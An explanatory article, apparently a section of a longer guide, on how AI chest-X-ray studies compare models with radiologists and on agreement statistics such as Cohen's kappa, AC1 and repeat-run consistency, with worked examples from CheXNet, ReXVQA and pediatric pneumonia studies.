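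The model's 61% and the 60% in Chen and colleagues' analysis measure different things. One is for five answers on a random sample of films, and the other is for three categories on disputed films only.

The main aim of the 2022 study was to use the disagreements between readers. Most teams train a model on the final label and discard the individual readings. Mwaniki and colleagues trained their network to predict a reader's answer from the film and a code identifying that reader. The network learned how much weight each of the 18 readers and arbitrators gave to different features of an image. For a new film, it predicted all 18 answers and averaged them.

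This raised accuracy from 59% to 61%. The abstract gives the improvement as 3.4%, which is the relative gain. On a test set of about 835 films, two percentage points is around 17 films, and the team used only one split of the data, so some of the gain could be luck. Larger versions of the network also improved, by one and three points, but they were tested on the same films.

### CAD4Kids

CAD4Kids, the program for young children that scored an AUC of 0.85, was an earlier attempt at the same task. It outlines the lungs and analyses their texture, whereas Chen and colleagues' network learned which features to use. The CAD4Kids developers compared their program with the majority view of three radiologists on 858 films from PERCH's South African site. When they left out the normal films, so that the program had to distinguish primary endpoint pneumonia from other infiltrates, its AUC fell to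 0.81.

Chen and colleagues present their 0.928 as an improvement on this, and suggest that either the method or the larger number of films could be responsible. The choice of films may also explain some of the difference. South African films seem harder than most in PERCH, since Mwaniki and colleagues' model got only 53% of them right, compared with 71% of those from Bangladesh. The two teams also used different reference standards. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the method would require running both programs on the same films and scoring them against the same labels.

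## Who are the human readers, and is their test fair?

The readers of PERCH's disputed films were at a disadvantage because the researchers chose films those same readers had disagreed about. Most teams avoid this problem, but they still have to decide which readers to recruit, what to show them and what to ask them. These decisions can change the readers' score by more than the gap between their score and the model's.

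### Whom to recruit and what to show them

The most useful comparison is between a model and the people who would read the film if the hospital didn't have it. At a large children's hospital, that is a paediatric radiologist. At a small hospital in a poorer country, it may be a general clinician, and a model that does worse than a paediatric radiologist could still be an improvement there. In the Geneva study of adults, the radiologists were right more often than the emergency physicians, so a model with accuracy between theirs would do better or worse than "doctors" depending on which group the study recruited.

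The number of readers also matters, because individuals differ so much. One reader found pneumonia on 8% of Cherian and colleagues' films, and another found it on 61%. A team that had recruited only one of these two would have had a very odd human benchmark.

Working conditions in a study can also differ from those in a hospital. A hospital radiologist normally has a good screen, any earlier films and a note on why the child needs the X-ray. There may also be a lateral view, taken from the side, which shows parts of the lung that the heart hides from the front. In a study, the same radiologist may get only one frontal image per child, a list of boxes to tick and several hundred films to read.

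The usual argument for these restrictions is that the model gets only the frontal image, so the readers should too. That is reasonable for testing whether the model or the radiologists can get more out of one image. But the restrictions handicap the radiologists more, because they have learned to read the image alongside the rest of the case, while the model has only ever worked from the image. To find out what a hospital would gain from the model, researchers have to let the radiologists work as they normally do.

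### CheXNet

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs, mostly of adults. For the test, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 films for 14 findings, including pneumonia. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one specialised in chest imaging. They had no patient information, earlier films or lateral views, and they didn't know how common each disease was in the set.

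The researchers expected these conditions to hold the radiologists back. They cited evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the lateral view. They also cited a 1985 study of trainees reading children's chest X-rays as evidence of the value of earlier films. They therefore called their estimate of human performance "conservative", meaning it was probably too low.

The study had no separate reference standard, so the team scored the radiologists against one another. The final version of the paper uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

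F1 = 2 × cases found ÷ (2 × cases found + false alarms + cases missed)

The model in the earlier example of 200 films found 72 pneumonias, missed 8 and raised 18 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.85. The scores in CheXNet were much lower:

| | F1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 | 0.309 to 0.453 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 | 0.282 to 0.428 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 | 0.291 to 0.435 |
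| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 | 0.390 to 0.492 |
| Average radiologist | 0.387 | 0.330 to 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.481 |

The model did better than the average radiologist, as the abstract says. But the abstract also says that the model detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", and one of the four radiologists scored slightly higher than the model. *Will the computer see you now*, Gichoya and Borstelmann's account of an online discussion with the CheXNet team in January 2018, identifies that radiologist as the chest specialist.

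All the scores are low because the radiologists often disagreed. F1 measures agreement here, because it stays the same whichever reader's labels count as correct. Switching readers only turns false alarms into missed cases and missed cases into false alarms. If two radiologists each call 50 films pneumonia and only 20 films are on both lists, the F1 is 0.40.

The final version implies that the team scored each radiologist against four sets of labels, three from the other radiologists and one from CheXNet. If so, the radiologists' average agreement with one another was (4 × 0.387 − 0.435) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. Gichoya and Borstelmann mention only the other radiologists' labels. If they are right, the average was 0.39. Either way, CheXNet's labels matched the radiologists' labels slightly better than the radiologists' labels matched one another.

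A model can agree with radiologists more than they agree with one another without being better at finding pneumonia. If four people guess how many sweets are in a jar, a guess in the middle of theirs will usually be closer to each of their guesses than those guesses are to one another, even if all four are far too high. CheXNet was trained on labels that software had extracted from a large number of radiology reports, so it may well have learned something close to the average radiologist's opinion.

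Some of the disagreement was probably about words. The 14 findings listed pneumonia, consolidation, infiltration and atelectasis separately. Gichoya and Borstelmann point out that pus, blood, fluid and collapsed lung are hard to tell apart on a film, and that radiologists can use several of these terms interchangeably. If two radiologists saw the same pale patch and one ticked "pneumonia" while the other ticked only "consolidation", the study counted a disagreement about pneumonia.

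### What the public heard

Stanford's announcement made a stronger claim than the final paper. Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, wrote that CheXNet had outperformed all four radiologists, based on the first version of the paper, which had appeared two days earlier. In an early version, the team compared each radiologist with the majority vote of the other three, and all four operating points lay below the model's ROC curve. Gichoya and Borstelmann write that the scoring was unfair to the radiologists until the latest version. They add that Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who reviewed the work, praised the team for correcting it.

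Oakden-Rayner also objected to the word "diagnosing", because an X-ray is only one part of diagnosing pneumonia. According to Practical Patient Care, he thought the paper itself was carefully worded and referred only to detecting pneumonia on X-rays. He was more critical of a tweet by Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford group, and of the journalists who repeated it.

Other critics questioned the training labels. Oakden-Rayner compared several hundred of them with the images and judged only 30% to 40% of the pneumonia labels correct, while Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning specialist on the same panel, put the figure at 60%. These errors are a good reason to doubt what the model had learned, but they don't directly affect the comparison, because the team scored it with the radiologists' own labels.

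### CheXNeXt

A year later, much of the same team ran a better test. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* compared a model, CheXNeXt, with six fully qualified radiologists and three senior residents from three institutions. A separate group of three chest specialists set the reference standard. The nine readers could zoom in and adjust the contrast, but they again had no patient information or earlier films. They took an average of 240 minutes to read the 420 films, or about 34 seconds per film to answer 14 questions, while CheXNeXt took a minute and a half for the whole set.

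Here are the AUCs for six of the 14 findings:

| Finding | Radiologists | CheXNeXt | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | CheXNeXt |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | Neither |
| Fibrosis (scarred lung) | 0.897 | 0.806 | Neither |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | Radiologists |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | Radiologists |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | Radiologists |

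The paper says that CheXNeXt reached "radiologist-level performance" on 11 findings, meaning it was not significantly worse than the radiologists on them. This generous definition includes fibrosis, where the radiologists were ahead by nine points but the margin of error was too large for the difference to be significant.

The new test no longer supported the claim that the model was better than the radiologists at detecting pneumonia, but it didn't refute the claim either. The results were compatible with anything from a clear lead for the radiologists to a clear lead for the model. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human AUC, because the researchers had to estimate a curve for the whole group from nine operating points, one for each reader.

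### The best reader, the average reader or the vote

"The radiologist" in a headline can mean several things. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* (Enshaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to compare them. Four radiologists in Toronto, with 8 to 20 years of experience, sorted films of adults into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. The reference standard was a PCR test for the infections and the original radiology report for the normal films.

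| | Accuracy | COVID-19 cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 59.1% | 18.0% |
| Reader 2 | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| Reader 3 | 71.2% | 51.7% |
| Reader 4 | 67.5% | 31.3% |
| Average of the four | 69.1% | 43.8% |
| Vote of the four | 71.8% | 46.0% |
| Model | 76.4% | 74.6% |

According to the abstract, the model was more accurate than "four experienced radiologists", by 76.4% to 71.8%. The 71.8% is the accuracy of the radiologists' vote. It would be equally true to report that the model beat the average radiologist by seven points or that it lost to the best one by two. Reader 2 did significantly better than the model on seven of the eight test sets that the team drew from its films.

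(Reader 2 had also outlined the chest or the infected areas on some of the hospital's films to help train the model, so may have seen some of the test films before.)

The vote did worse than Reader 2. A vote helps most when readers' errors are unrelated, but most of these readers erred in the same direction because they were reluctant to call a film COVID-19, and they could outvote Reader 2. Reader 1 found only 18% of the cases but was right 98.5% of the time when calling a film COVID-19. Such caution may do little harm in a hospital, where a swab can settle the diagnosis, but it greatly lowered Reader 1's accuracy in the study.

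The test also favoured the model because it had trained for exactly this task on films from the same hospital, whereas radiologists rarely have to tell one virus from another using the film alone. The model could learn how common each group was, as well as clues other than signs of disease, such as age. Mean age was 49 for patients with normal films, 59 for those with COVID-19, and about 75 for those with other viruses. A model could learn that a patient in this collection whose chest looks elderly probably doesn't have COVID-19, which a radiologist would have no reason to assume. The films of other viruses also dated from before the pandemic, so differences in equipment or procedure could have helped the model. Enshaei and colleagues cropped the images to the chest, which removes clues at the edges but not signs of age.

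These results also leave out 119 COVID-19 films on which at least three of the four radiologists saw nothing abnormal. With those films included, accuracy fell to 74.9% for Reader 2, 72.1% for the model and 68.2% for the vote, so the order didn't change.

### MedGemma against three residents

In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), MedGemma scored 83.8% and the best human reader scored 77.3%. The paper is inconsistent about who the readers were. The abstract describes them as three radiology residents, but much of the text calls them "radiologists". The paper also presents the result as the first time AI consistently exceeded "expert human evaluation", a claim that a win over residents can't support.

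The other two residents scored 69.7% and 65.7%. The paper reports 200 cases, but all four percentages fit 198 questions. With 198 questions, MedGemma would have answered 166 correctly and the best resident 153, a difference of 13.

The task also differed from a radiologist's job. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions from radiology reports, without seeing the images, and nearly three-quarters of them were about which finding was present or absent. A radiologist at work has to notice a finding without first seeing it listed among four options. The answers also came from the reports, so some may reflect a patient's history or earlier films that the residents didn't have.

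Pal and colleagues checked the questions. In an early sample of 120, experts found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, and the team revised its method. A later check of 200 questions found only one that didn't match its image, so the answer key is less likely to explain the residents' low scores. But the residents agreed strongly with one another, and less with the models. It would help if an experienced chest radiologist reviewed the questions where readers agree with one another but not with the key, since some of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

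Only one of the eight models, MedGemma, clearly beat the best resident. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, got one more question right than the resident, and the other six scored lower. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest general-purpose models can do.

### Why the average reader looks worse than the real ones

Researchers often summarize their readers by averaging their sensitivities and, separately, their specificities, which makes the readers look less skilled than they are.

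Suppose that every film gives a reader some level of suspicion that the child has pneumonia. Among healthy children, these levels form a bell curve. Among children with pneumonia, they form a bell curve of the same shape, but higher up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and describes how well the reader can tell the groups apart. The reader says "pneumonia" whenever the suspicion passes a personal threshold.

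Take two readers who both have a d′ of 2. The cautious one sets the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the healthy peak, which only 5% of healthy films exceed. That is 0.36 below the pneumonia peak, so 64% of pneumonias exceed it. The eager one sets the threshold just 0.25 above the healthy peak, which gives a false-positive rate of 40% and a sensitivity of 96%. Now add a model with the same d′ of 2 and give it the readers' average false-positive rate:

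| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 5% | 64% |
| Eager reader | 40% | 96% |
| Average of the two readers | 22.5% | 80% |
| Model | 22.5% | 89% |

The model seems to be nine points better than the average radiologist, although the model and the two radiologists are equally skilled. Both radiologists are on the same ROC curve, but their average is the point halfway along a straight line between them, which lies below the curve because the curve bows upwards.

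A model can be worse than both readers and still appear to beat their average. Both readers are on the same ROC curve, which has an AUC of 0.92. A model with a d′ of 1.6 has an AUC of 0.87, but its curve passes just above the readers' average point.

The further apart the readers' thresholds are, the larger the error. If their false-positive rates had been 15% and 30%, the model's apparent lead would have been only about one point. Judging by Cherian and colleagues' readers, the thresholds may be very far apart on children's films.

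Oakden-Rayner and Lyle Palmer describe this problem in *Docs are ROCs* (2020), citing a review in which at least 70% of the studies comparing AI with doctors reported such averages. They propose a method from meta-analysis, where statisticians combine a test's sensitivities and specificities from many studies. *Docs are ROCs* treats each reader as a study and fits a summary ROC curve through all the readers' points. The model's curve can then be compared with the readers' curve instead of with an average point.

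Oakden-Rayner applied the method to CheXNet's four radiologists in a blog post also called *Docs are ROCs*. At the average reader's false-positive rate, the sensitivity of radiologists in general could have been anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The CheXNet team reported a much narrower interval for the average radiologist's F1, because averaging accounts for differences between films but not between readers.

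Another way to get a curve for a human reader is to ask how confident they are in each answer, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5, and treat each level as a threshold. Oakden-Rayner dislikes this because doctors rarely rate their confidence in practice. When researchers make them do it, the ratings tend to bunch at the two ends of the scale. All 51 imaging studies in one review used such ratings, including 31 on tasks for which doctors don't normally give a score.

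Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that summary curves still underestimate the readers in some simulations. *Human Versus Machine* (2021) makes the same complaint about averages but also objects to drawing ROC curves for people. It argues that a model can work at any threshold, whereas doctors have settled on thresholds that suit their patients. Few doctors work at the extremes, so a curve drawn by joining their points is too low there.

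The paper's alternative is to keep every reader as a separate point and calculate which one does the least harm, given the prevalence of the disease and the cost of each kind of error. Suppose the two readers and the model above each see 1,000 children, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The cautious reader misses 36 cases and raises 45 false alarms, the model misses 11 and raises about 203, and the eager reader misses 4 and raises 360. The best choice depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pneumonia:

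| One missed pneumonia is as bad as | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 false alarms | Cautious reader |
| 6 to 24 false alarms | Model |
| More than 24 false alarms | Eager reader |

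## What does Cohen's kappa say, and what does it hide?

Counting missed pneumonias or false alarms requires a reference standard. Researchers without one they trust often measure how well two sets of answers agree instead. The percentage of films on which the answers match is easy to understand but can mislead. Two readers who each call a random 5% of films pneumonia will agree on about 90% of them, because both nearly always say "normal". Cohen's kappa (κ), proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

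### From a table to a kappa

A small hospital may have only a printed film and a phone. Ridhi, Robert and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, tested whether qXR, the commercial program, gives the same answer about tuberculosis for a smartphone photo of a film as for the digital original. They used pairs of images from 1,278 patients in Bihar, India, nearly all of them over 15. (Some of the researchers work for Qure.ai, which makes the program.)

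| | Photo positive | Photo negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positive | 678 | 57 | 735 |
| Original negative | 64 | 479 | 543 |
| Total | 742 | 536 | 1,278 |

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of pairs with matching answers. Here it is (678 + 479) ÷ 1,278, or 90.5%.

The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated but qXR still flagged 57.5% of the originals and 58.1% of the photos. Both answers would then be positive for 57.5% × 58.1% = 33.4% of the pairs and both negative for 42.5% × 41.9% = 17.8%, so p_e is 51.2%.

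That makes κ (0.905 − 0.512) ÷ (1 − 0.512), or 0.81. The top of the fraction is how far the agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Many papers label κ values using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. Not everyone uses their scale. *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* (Rotem-Grunbaum, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) calls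 a κ of 0.505 "moderate", while Ridhi and colleagues call 0.53 "weak". It's safer to rely on the number than on the label, and safer still to check the table from which κ was calculated.

### The same agreement, a different kappa

Here are two invented comparisons between a pair of readers, each on 1,000 radiographs:

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 450 | 20 |
| Only reader A says yes | 50 | 50 |
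| Only reader B says yes | 50 | 50 |
| Both say no | 450 | 880 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The readers disagree on 100 films in both cases, yet κ falls from 0.80 to 0.23. When a finding is rare, two readers mostly agree by chance because both usually say no. Here, chance agreement is 87%, which is 13 percentage points below perfect agreement. The readers' actual agreement is 3 points above chance, so κ is 3/13, or 0.23.

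*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this the "Kappa paradox". But the low κ reflects a real problem. At least one reader reported the rare finding on 120 films, and both reported it on only 20 of them. A doctor who wants to know which children have the disease would be right to worry about that, even though the readers agreed on 90% of all films.

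The paradox is more troublesome when someone compares models from different studies. Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and measure its agreement with a perfect reference standard:

| Prevalence | κ |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (as in the Guangzhou test set) | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20.9% (as in the Freiburg sample) | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.43 |

The model is right on 90% of films in every row. A worse model, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, would have a κ of 0.60 at a prevalence of 50%. That is higher than the better model's κ at a prevalence of 10%, although the worse model makes twice as many errors. Kappas from different test sets therefore can't be used to rank models.

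Readers' thresholds affect κ too. Two people can rank films from least to most suspicious in the same order and still have a very low κ, just because they use different thresholds for calling a film positive. In Cherian and colleagues' study, one reader found pneumonia on 8% of the films and another on 61%. Their κ could not have been above about 0.11, even if the second reader had flagged every film that the first did.

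Still, κ exposes one kind of useless model that accuracy can flatter. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Binary Classification of Pediatric Chest X-Rays*, researchers gave five general-purpose models 1,000 Guangzhou films, half of them normal and half showing bacterial pneumonia. Claude 4 Sonnet called every film pneumonia. Its accuracy was 50%, and it would have been 62.5% on the official test set, but its κ would be 0 on both. When half of the films show disease, κ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. By that rule, GPT-4.1, which had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 76%, had a κ of 0.60. GPT-4o found 99% of the pneumonias but cleared only 18% of the normal films, for a κ of 0.17. (All five models are now old.)

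### Weighted kappa

Cohen's original κ treats all disagreements alike, which makes less sense when the answers have an order. Under the WHO's rules, a reader who calls a normal film "other infiltrates" is less wrong than one who calls it primary endpoint pneumonia. Weighted κ penalizes larger disagreements more. A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

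Suppose two readers each sort 100 films into 50 normal, 30 with other infiltrates and 20 with primary endpoint pneumonia, and they agree on 80. The weighted kappa depends on what the other 20 disagreements are:

| The 20 disagreements | Unweighted κ | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between neighbouring categories | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| All between normal and pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

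Weighting separates a harmless pattern of disagreement from a dangerous one. But the table shows how much the choice of weights matters, so a weighted kappa means little unless the paper states them. Weighting also requires categories that can be ranked, and "uninterpretable" has no natural place on a scale from normal to pneumonia.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used quadratically weighted kappa to measure how consistently general-purpose models performed on 50 radiology cases over three runs. GPT-5 had a mean κ of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.1 had −0.01, and the paper rates its consistency as poor. That may be unfair, because a model that fails nearly every case is subject to the kappa paradox. If two runs each get one case right, but not the same one, they agree on the other 48 cases and κ is still −0.02, the lowest value the paper reports for Claude Opus 4.1.

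### More than two readers

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of answers, whereas Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, handles any number. For each film, Fleiss' kappa takes the share of reader pairs that agree. If two of three readers say pneumonia and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees. It then averages this share over all the films and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, calculated from everyone's pooled answers.

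Fleiss' kappa can be used when different people read different films, which makes it practical for very large projects. But one number for a whole group can hide an unusual reader. Suppose three readers all call the same share of films positive. Two of them always agree, and the third has a κ of only 0.40 with each of them. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.60, the same as if every pair had a κ of 0.60. Fleiss' kappa is also as sensitive to prevalence as Cohen's.

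### Two attempts to remove the prevalence effect

Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets the agreement expected by chance at 50% for any yes-or-no question, which simplifies the formula to 2 × p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. Agreement of 90% then always gives 0.80, however rare the finding is. PABAK is therefore easy to compare across test sets, but it only rescales the percentage agreement and adds no information.

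The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, called AC1. For a yes-or-no question, it sets the agreement expected by chance at 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of films that the two readers call positive. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this value can never exceed 50%. It also falls as a finding becomes rarer, while the chance agreement in Cohen's formula rises. In the rare-finding example, π is 7%, so chance agreement is 13% under AC1 and 87% under Cohen's kappa.

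Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) argued for AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, using interviews with 67 psychiatric patients, though Gwet was a coauthor. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage, but warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or applying Landis and Koch's labels to it.

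The case against AC1 is clearest with a model that never finds anything. The last row of this table describes one that says "normal" to all 1,000 films, 50 of which show pneumonia:

| | Agreement | κ | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common finding, two readers | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare finding, two readers | 90% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Model that always says "normal" | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

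An AC1 of 0.95 looks superb for a model that misses every case. Cohen's kappa gives it the zero it deserves.

Ridhi and colleagues reported all of these statistics side by side. They also had two radiologists read both versions of every image, so the table shows how consistent each radiologist was, as well as qXR:

| | Agreement | κ | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
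| Radiologist 1 | 76.4% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Radiologist 2 | 92.6% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

κ and AC1 barely differ here because the panel of radiologists found signs of tuberculosis on 53% of the originals. They would differ greatly at the lower prevalence of a screening programme. If qXR had changed its answer for the same 121 patients but flagged both images for only 30, κ would be 0.28 and AC1 would be 0.89.

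No single number solves this problem, so the best remedy is to publish the four counts in the table, which let readers calculate every version themselves. Researchers can also report agreement on positive and negative films separately. Positive agreement uses the same formula as the F1 score in CheXNet. In the rare-finding example, positive agreement is 29% and negative agreement is 95%. Together, these two figures describe the readers better than 0.23, 0.80 or 0.89 does.

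### How well doctors agree on children's films

On nights and weekends, emergency doctors at Schneider Children's Medical Center in Israel read chest X-rays themselves, and a radiologist reports on them later. Rotem-Grunbaum and colleagues compared the two readings for 1,373 X-rays taken in 2019. They coded each reading using the WHO's categories, plus a few others such as pneumothorax, and got a κ of 0.505.

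Earlier studies, most of which asked doctors to read films without seeing the patient, had found kappas between 0.2 and 0.68. The team expected agreement to be higher when doctors had seen the child. Seeing the child doesn't seem to have helped much, though differences in prevalence make the comparison with earlier studies uncertain. Experience also made little difference, with a kappa of 0.495 for residents and 0.512 for fully qualified paediatricians.

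Time of day may matter more. The κ was 0.544 before midnight and 0.391 after it, though the margins of error overlap slightly. A panel of three paediatricians also judged whether each disagreement would have changed the child's care. Leaving out cases of partial agreement, the panel found such disagreements in 26% of films taken after midnight and 19% of the others. The gap may arise because only residents work there after midnight, but tiredness or a different mix of patients could also explain it.

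κ also combines very different mistakes, such as a needless course of antibiotics and an untreated pneumonia, in one number. In this study, when the researchers reduced the readings to whether the child needed antibiotics, κ was 0.508. By the radiologists' readings, 122 children received antibiotics because an emergency doctor had misread the film, and 79 who needed antibiotics did not get them.

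Agreement also depends on the finding. For Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries described what they saw on adult films from CheXpert. At least two people read each of 22,712 films. These are some of the values of Fleiss' kappa:

| Finding | κ |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 |
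| Fracture | 0.70 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |

κ falls when a finding is rare, so pneumonia's low value could partly reflect how seldom readers mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues argue that unclear definitions matter more, because fractures were also rare and still had a κ of 0.70. Their explanation seems plausible, since readers can use different words for the same pale patch, as they may have in CheXNet.

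These figures also depend on the study, not just on the finding. For partly collapsed lung, the CheXthought readers had a κ of 0.69, while the two Cambridge consultants who labelled images without any patient history had a κ of 0.15. Most of the CheXthought films came with some clinical information, which can give readers a clue to the answer.

### What a model's kappa means

Agreement between readers shows how repeatable a judgement is. When κ measures a model's agreement, its meaning depends on whether the model is compared with an individual reader or with the reference standard.

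Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show pneumonia. A radiologist misses 40 of them and raises no false alarms. Model A gives the same answer as the radiologist on every film. Model B finds all 100 pneumonias but raises 62 false alarms.

| | Missed | False alarms | κ with the radiologist | κ with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 40 | 0 | – | 0.73 |
| Model A | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 0 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

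Model A's perfect κ with the radiologist shows only that the two always agree, including on the 40 pneumonias they both miss. Model B finds every pneumonia but has a much lower κ with the radiologist, so a team that used the radiologist as its benchmark would prefer model A.

Models A and B have the same κ against the reference standard, even though all of model A's errors are missed cases and all of model B's are false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity show this difference, so a paper that has a reference standard has little reason to make κ its main result.

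A κ between a model and a radiologist is more useful alongside a κ between two radiologists on the same films. If the values are similar, the model agrees with radiologists about as well as they agree with one another. That would help a team that wants to replace one of two routine readers with a model, but it would not show that the model or either radiologist is right. In CheXthought, readers agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax (κ = 0.92) but mentioned only 55% of those recorded in the original reports. Either the reports or the readers must be wrong about many of the rest, and κ cannot be used to tell which.

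Ridhi and colleagues compared qXR with a majority vote of radiologists and had no laboratory results, so they reported "positive percent agreement" (92%) and "negative percent agreement" (82%) instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the names make clear that the program was measured against radiologists' opinions.

### Asking the same model twice

Kappa can also measure how consistently a model gives the same answer when run again on the same image. General-purpose chatbots often vary because they generate text partly at random, whereas an ordinary image classifier normally gives the same score each time.

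In *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* (2025), Gillette, Lu and Heston, working at Washington State University and the University of Washington, tested how consistently four models classify children's chest X-rays. They showed ChatGPT o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 each of 44 Guangzhou radiographs twice, asking for an answer of "bacterial", "viral" or "normal" each time. The two answers matched on 60.2% of films overall, and on 46% to 71% depending on the model.

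The team did not report κ. If the models had used the three answers equally often, chance would produce 33% agreement, and 60.2% agreement would give a κ of about 0.40. If they favoured one answer, chance agreement would be higher and κ lower.

The same study reported an average accuracy of 31% and described it as chance level. That may not be right because, according to the paper, a model was correct only when both its answers matched the reference. A model that guessed, but repeated its guess 60% of the time, would meet that standard on only about 20% of films. Chance would be 33% only if the team had counted each answer separately. The university's press release, *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray*, added to the confusion by comparing the models to a coin flip, although they had three answers to choose from.

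People aren't perfectly consistent either. In the Bihar study, Radiologist 1 gave different answers for the original and the photo of the same film 24% of the time. This isn't a direct comparison, because the two images were not identical and there were only two possible answers.

Chatbots may be less consistent when they read children's films. Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each read the films of 172 patients with a pneumothorax three times. Depending on the model, the answers were a mixture of right and wrong for 9% to 28% of patients over 12 and for 54% to 71% of the 24 younger children. The younger group is small, but the gap is large for all three models.

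In the same study, Gemini 2.0 had a κ of 1.00 for large pneumothoraces in patients over 12. It gave the same answer all three times for each of the 103 patients, but that answer was wrong for 41 of them.

### Retests with 2026 models

Newer models have given more consistent answers across repeated runs, at least on some tasks. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) asked three models which tubes and catheters were visible on chest radiographs, and ran 50 cases three times. The table gives the average κ between runs. GPT-4o is the oldest model.

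| Device | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Stomach tube | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Central venous catheter | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter (in the lung artery) | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row probably reflect the most consistent answers, even though they look like the worst results. Güzel and colleagues attribute them to "consistent absence", meaning that the models repeatedly answered that there was no such catheter. If a model answers no every time, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Despite this consistency, Claude missed 98% of these catheters and Gemini missed 92% on the full set of 4,813 films.

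Kappa can also be near zero for a model that is nearly always right. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, tested five models on 50 X-rays of broken wrists, giving each model every X-ray five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the fracture in 249 of 250 attempts, but its kappa was about zero. Every X-ray showed a fracture, so the agreement expected by chance was 99.2%, the same as the observed agreement to one decimal place.

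Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.78 on a harder question, whether the fracture extended into the joint, but it was right only 52% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 62% of the time. The high κ means that when the model was wrong, asking it again would usually produce the same mistake.

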